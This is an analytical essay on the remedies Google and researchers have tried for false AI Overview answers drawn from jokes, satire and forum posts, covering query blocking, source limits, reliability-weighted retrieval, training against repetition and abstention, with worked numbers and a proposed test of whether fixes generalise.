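Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced the company's first broad set of fixes in a post on 30 May 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). Google (2024) reported more than a dozen technical improvements and described a few of them. Some limit which queries get an overview. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, which should not get one, and restricted overviews for types of query where they had not been helpful.

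Blocking overviews for a query prevents any wrong overviews for that query. Ahdritz and Kleiman noted that overviews were still off for the glue and rock queries in July 2025, more than a year later. That could mean Google did not trust its other fixes to handle those queries. But Google also had little to gain from switching the overviews back on, since few people need answers to those queries and another wrong answer would have made the news.

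The remedy means that fewer searches get an overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low* reports data from BrightEdge, a company that sells search-optimisation software, showing a fall from 11% of queries to 7% in June 2024. Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews* reports an earlier fall from 27% to 11% within a week of the launch. That fall came before Reid's post, so the fixes she announced cannot have caused it. Overviews also disappeared entirely from the entertainment searches BrightEdge tracked and halved for education, from 26% to 13%, according to the same article, though few of those searches can have been nonsensical.

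With the illustrative values from the error formula, 1,000 of every 100,000 searches fall into data voids, where 45.8% of overviews are false. The other 99,000 are common queries, where 6.4% are false. A detector that blocked overviews for 80% of the void searches and, by mistake, 5% of the common ones would prevent about 680 false overviews but withhold about 5,070 that were not false, or more than seven for each false one. Blocking may still be worthwhile, because users keep the ordinary links. But the bad page also stays in the search results, and a featured snippet can still quote it, as one did with the glue advice in June 2024.

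### Limiting forums and satire

Google also limited satire and humour in overviews, and restricted user-written posts where they could give misleading advice. These limits address the rock and glue answers, and should also work for queries nobody has reported.

BrightEdge's data suggest that the limit on user posts had a large effect at first. Tom's Guide reported that by July 2024 citations of Reddit had fallen by 85.71% and those of Quora, a question-and-answer site, by 99.69%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Barely Showing Reddit Or Quora Citations Anymore* (2024) repeats the 85% figure but also describes a chart in which Reddit drops from about 4% of overviews to under 0.05%. These figures are inconsistent, since an 85% fall from 4% would leave about 0.6%. Some of the fall may also have come from the query restrictions, if Google stopped showing overviews for the kinds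 of question where they had cited forums.

Reddit links were soon back in AI Overviews. Profound, a marketing firm, counted citations from August 2024 to June 2025 and found that Reddit was the top source for AI Overviews, at 21%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025). Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reported a count by another firm, Ahrefs, in which Reddit appeared in 5.5% of overviews, more than any other source. In March 2026 Peec AI, which also sells analytics, ranked Reddit first or second in every product it tested, including AI Overviews. Balami's *Reddit gets 7% of retail AI Overview citations* found that Reddit links made up 7.06% of 5.4 million citations for shopping searches between April and June 2026.

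These percentages can't be read as a trend, because each firm chose its own searches and some counted overviews while others counted citations. The Washington University audit, which used trending searches, found Reddit in less than 1% of citations. Only BrightEdge compared the periods just before and after Google's change. The counts do support the conclusion that Google cut back sharply on Reddit in mid-2024 and that the cut did not last. They can't show whether Google now filters out the jokes and keeps the useful comments, which would be a better fix than excluding Reddit.

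ChatGPT may have made a similar cut two years later. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, while its citations in AI Overviews fell by 11%. Promptwatch, which collected the data, suspected a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but could not rule out a fault in its own collection.

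Forums contain information that no official page has, as Google concedes in its own post, so limiting them can remove useful answers. In the earlier figures for dishwasher advice, serious forum comments were wrong 10% of the time and the model alone was wrong 30% of the time. If jokes are always wrong and the model repeats whatever comment it retrieves, removing forums reduces errors only when more than about 22% of the retrieved comments are jokes. The share of jokes is surely below 22% for dishwasher repairs, but it could be close to 100% for a question about eating rocks.

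Limiting satire has little downside of this kind, since few people want a joke as their answer, but satire is hard to identify. A list of satirical sites would exclude The Onion's copy of the rocks article but not ResFrac's, and it would miss the comedy on Radio France's site. A year after Google announced its limits, its AI even cited The Beaverton, an openly satirical publisher, on Cape Breton's time zone.

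### Ranking pages by reliability

A ranking penalty keeps more of the web available than a ban, because a penalised page can still appear when nothing better exists. In the method that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested, a document d gets the following score for a query q:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim is how closely the document's meaning matches the query, and λ(s) is a reliability score for the document's source type, s. The researchers set these scores by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-written posts and 0.30 for machine-written text.

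Suppose a search about cheese sliding off pizza finds two pages, with these invented similarities:

| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum joke about glue | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Newspaper's cooking advice | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the joke first, and adding the reliability score reverses the order. If the joke were the only page, it would still rank first after its score was multiplied by 0.40. In a data void, the method therefore also needs a minimum score below which the system won't use a page.

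Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on 10 health queries and 120 documents, 10 of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The misleading documents took 16 of the 50 top-five places under ordinary ranking and 14 under the new one. Their number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The overall reduction is small, even though the test made the task easy by labelling every misleading document as user-written or machine-written. With so few queries, the researchers did not test for statistical significance, and they acknowledge that a page with a false source label would escape the penalty.

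ResFrac's page would partly escape it without being mislabelled. The closest category for a company's website is probably "organisation report", which scores 0.70. If the rocks article had a similarity of 0.90, it would get 0.63, ahead of the 0.585 for a government nutrition page with a similarity of 0.65.

Scoring sources by type also favours established publishers, even when a small one is right. Ben Black's own page about Cwmbran's roundabouts carried a notice that the story was a prank, while UPI's report did not. If the system treated Black's site, Cwmbran Life, as a blog and UPI as established news, it would rank UPI's uncorrected report above Black's page. *Whose Facts Win?* raises the broader concern that outside interests can capture institutions and that an institutional view can drown out individuals who know better.

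Automatic updates could deepen this advantage and leave good blogs no chance to earn a better score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting the reliability scores after each query, using perfect feedback about which documents were relevant. After 10 queries, the government score rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the score for blogs stayed at 0.50. The researchers explain that types of source that never reached the top five received no update.

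### Estimating reliability from agreement

Instead of assigning scores by type, a system can estimate how reliable each source is. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this with a method called RA-RAG, which checks how often sources agree with one another:

1. A language model answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents, or replies "I don't know" if a source has nothing relevant.
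2. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weight.
3. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that matched the winning ones.
4. Its weight becomes Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The vote and the estimates then repeat until the weights settle.

To answer a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them.

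One of the paper's examples is a question about when the eighth season of the television series Shameless would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct date, November 2017, and the other three had no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018. Weighting the sources by estimated reliability favors 2017, because the two wrong sources had reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and a combined weight of 1.48, while the correct source had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

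Consulting only a few sources uses far fewer tokens. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, consulting all of them took about 627,000 tokens per question and gave 78.0% accuracy, while consulting only a few took about 5,400 tokens and gave 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check claims whose truth they already knew. The estimates were fairly close to the true values: 0.175 and 0.539 for the politicians, against 0.165 and 0.606, and 0.660 for the X account, against 0.738. The system judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 79.5% of the X account's, which the researchers attribute to a lack of other sources on recent events. They expect the same difficulty with specialised topics, so data voids weaken this remedy too.

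Copying is a more serious problem, because the method can rate sources as reliable merely because they share the same text. Suppose two independent sites are each right 90% of the time, while three sites copy the same text and are right 60% of the time. The three copies form a majority on every question in the first vote, so their estimated reliability is 100%. Each independent site's estimate is only about 54%, which is how often it and the copies are both right, assuming their wrong answers rarely match. The method would then give the copies more weight and repeat the error in the next round. Hwang and colleagues describe no such copying among their simulated sources. On the web, the machine-written articles about Google's "Perspective" update might have looked like this kind of agreement.

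### Training the model to weigh sources

The experiment with repeated tables in *Whose Facts Win?* also produced a training method against repetition. The researchers took Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained it to answer as if a repeated table had appeared only once. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, supplied the target answers. The training minimised the following quantity:

L = 0.2 × D(T(U), S(U)) + 0.8 × D(T(U), S(R))

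U is a prompt with two conflicting tables, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. T and S are the answer probabilities of the teacher (the original model) and the student (the model being trained). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's when neither table is repeated, and the second trains the student to match those same teacher answers when one table is repeated.

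The researchers combined this training with a prompt that asked the model to consider credibility. When a government table conflicted with an unattributed one, repeating the unattributed table shifted the original model's answers by 45.9 percentage points. With the training and prompt, the shift was 9.55 points, a 79.2% reduction. When nothing was repeated, the model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. When the competing source was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

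By design, the method preserves whatever preferences the model already has, so it cannot teach a model to distrust satire. It may also overcorrect. After training, when two people each supplied a table, the model treated them more like two people named above a single table. That is right when one of them copied the other, but it gives the evidence too little weight when both checked the fact independently. The researchers do not know whether the training would work on realistic web pages, where copies are rarely identical.

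Developers can also label sources earlier, while the model first learns to predict text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more data.

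Adding a domain name to a question then steers the model's answers. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when they followed the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when they followed that of 4chan. This difference resembles source judgement, which is relevant to Ahdritz and Kleiman's suggestion that models weigh sources badly because training text seldom carries source labels. However, the average score was just as good when Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, so the benefit to that score apparently came from grouping documents by site, regardless of the site's name or reputation.

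*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) instead used labels describing a document's source, its type of content and how long its information was likely to stay valid. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the score was 36.6 with no label added to the questions, 35.1 with a label for opinion on 4chan and 40.4 with a label for an official FAQ. Yet leaving the source label out of training lowered the average score across 10 tests by only 0.05 points. The content labels include fiction, news and opinion but not satire, so none clearly fits an Onion article.

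Neither pretraining study gave a model several retrieved pages and checked which one its answer relied on. A label in front of a question affects how the model answers, but a search product needs the model to distinguish between the pages in its context. Both studies also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in Gao and colleagues' study and 1.6 billion in KoCo. Even if the approach works in search, it will fail on republished jokes unless the label describes the text as well as the site.

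### Abstaining and naming the source

The last chance to limit the damage comes when the model writes the answer. It can decline to answer, or show readers where the claim came from so they can judge it.

How often a system should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). CRAG's scoring sets c to 1, so the threshold is 50%. For a drug dose, where a mistake might do nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is 90%. A search product that uses one threshold for every question will abstain too often on questions about dishwashers or answer too often on questions about medicines.

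The system also needs a sound estimate of its chance of being right, and this is where abstention mostly fails at present. In the SMeL Test, models seldom declined to answer when they had only an untrustworthy page, even though they were instructed to decline. In *Whose Facts Win?*, naming the sources of two conflicting tables did not consistently make models more or less cautious. The probability of "Can't be answered" rose from 46.2% to 55.9% for one Qwen model and fell from 59.4% to 45.8% for a larger one. Both shifts could be reasonable, since a named source gives some grounds for choosing a table, but the models differed in whether they treated those grounds as enough.

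Naming the source in the text of an answer takes only a few words. "An 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called Fucksmith recommends adding glue" would have alerted almost everyone. A link at the end of the sentence is much less effective, since many readers never click it and it may lead to the wrong page, as the link to The Telegraph did in Gemini's answer about Elon Musk.

Attribution also fails when another site republishes a story. One version of the rock answer named ResFrac, but attribution would have helped only if the system had followed ResFrac's link back to The Onion and named it as the original publisher. Something similar applies to the Cwmbran overview if it drew on a copy.

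### Whether fixes converge

Google wrote that it works on updates that help broad sets of queries, "including new ones that we haven't seen yet". If that is right, each new joke should be less likely to fool the system than the last. The opposing view is that Google mostly removes errors after people report them, while new ones keep coming from the web.

A simple model shows why it matters whether fixes carry over to new cases. Let S be the number of questions that would currently produce a joke answer. Each month, g new ones appear as people publish pages and think of new questions, and the company removes a share h of the existing ones. S then settles at g/h. With 100 new ones a month and 20% removed, it settles at 500 and stays there. Removing errors twice as fast would halve that number. Halving the number of new errors would have the same effect, but a remedy can only do that if it works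 on cases nobody has reported yet.

Blocking a query does not change g, and it helps more when a few wordings cause most of the errors. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one billion searches produce 10,000 joke answers. Blocking 50 wordings would remove half the errors if 100 popular wordings caused them equally, but only 0.5% if every joke answer came from a different wording. The rarity of the rocks query suggests that many of these errors come from rare wordings. A detector for nonsensical questions in general does better than a list of blocked queries, but it would not help with a sensible question such as whether Cape Breton has its own time zone.

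Blocking a site prevents all future errors from that site, on any subject, but not errors from copies of its content elsewhere. Better source judgement is the only one of the three remedies that could work when the joke, the site and the question are all new. It is also the hardest to achieve, and the training studies above have so far achieved it only in part.

The next table gives a judgement, not a test result, about which fixes would have prevented four errors that came after Google's announcement.

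| Later error | Blocking the queries already reported | Limiting forums and known satirical sites | Better source judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue again, June 2024 | No | No, the source was a news article | Yes, if the system saw that the article was reporting a mistake |
| Cwmbran's roundabouts, April 2025 | No | No | Perhaps, by tracing the copies to the original |
| Cape Breton's time zone, June 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
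| Lily Ray's invented update, January 2026 | No | No | Perhaps, by requiring a second source |

The recurrences of June 2024 and April 2025 refute the strongest version of Google's claim, that its changes would cover every new case. The glue advice returned within weeks through a new wording and a new page. The roundabouts story appeared about ten months after the changes. It came from neither a forum nor a satirical newspaper, so the limits Google described would probably not have covered it.

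Like the other case reports, the recurrences are very weak evidence of how often such errors still happen, because neither search was typical and nobody counted similar searches that produced good answers. The number of public reports is also a poor guide. If the error rate fell by 90% while the number of overviews grew tenfold, people would have just as many bad answers to share. The recurrences therefore don't show whether the fixes prevented most new errors or hardly any.

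The remedies' own tests give slightly better evidence because some used new material. The training against repetition used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and it still worked when the researchers tested it with governments and social media users, although the tables and the kind of question stayed the same. RA-RAG used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others to test the answers, which shows that the estimates work for new questions but not for sources the system has never assessed.

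To test whether a fix to a search product carries over to new cases, a company could save the version from before the fix and run both versions on the same stored pages, since the live web changes between tests. People who had not worked on the fix would collect jokes from sites the developers had not examined, including some copies republished without a label saying they are jokes, and write ordinary questions that those pages seem to answer. They would also include questions that a forum comment or a small website answers correctly, since a system could pass the rest of the test by ignoring every such page.

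A fix that carries over should lower the adoption rate by a similar amount on old and new jokes, with little loss on the useful pages. If adoption fell from 40% to 2% on the glue and rock pages but only to 38% on new jokes, the company would have fixed little beyond its known errors. If adoption on the new jokes fell to about 20% instead, the fix would have carried over at least in part. With about 80 new jokes for each version of the product, the test would detect a fall from 40% to 20% about four times out of five. Outsiders can't run this comparison because they have no access to the old version.
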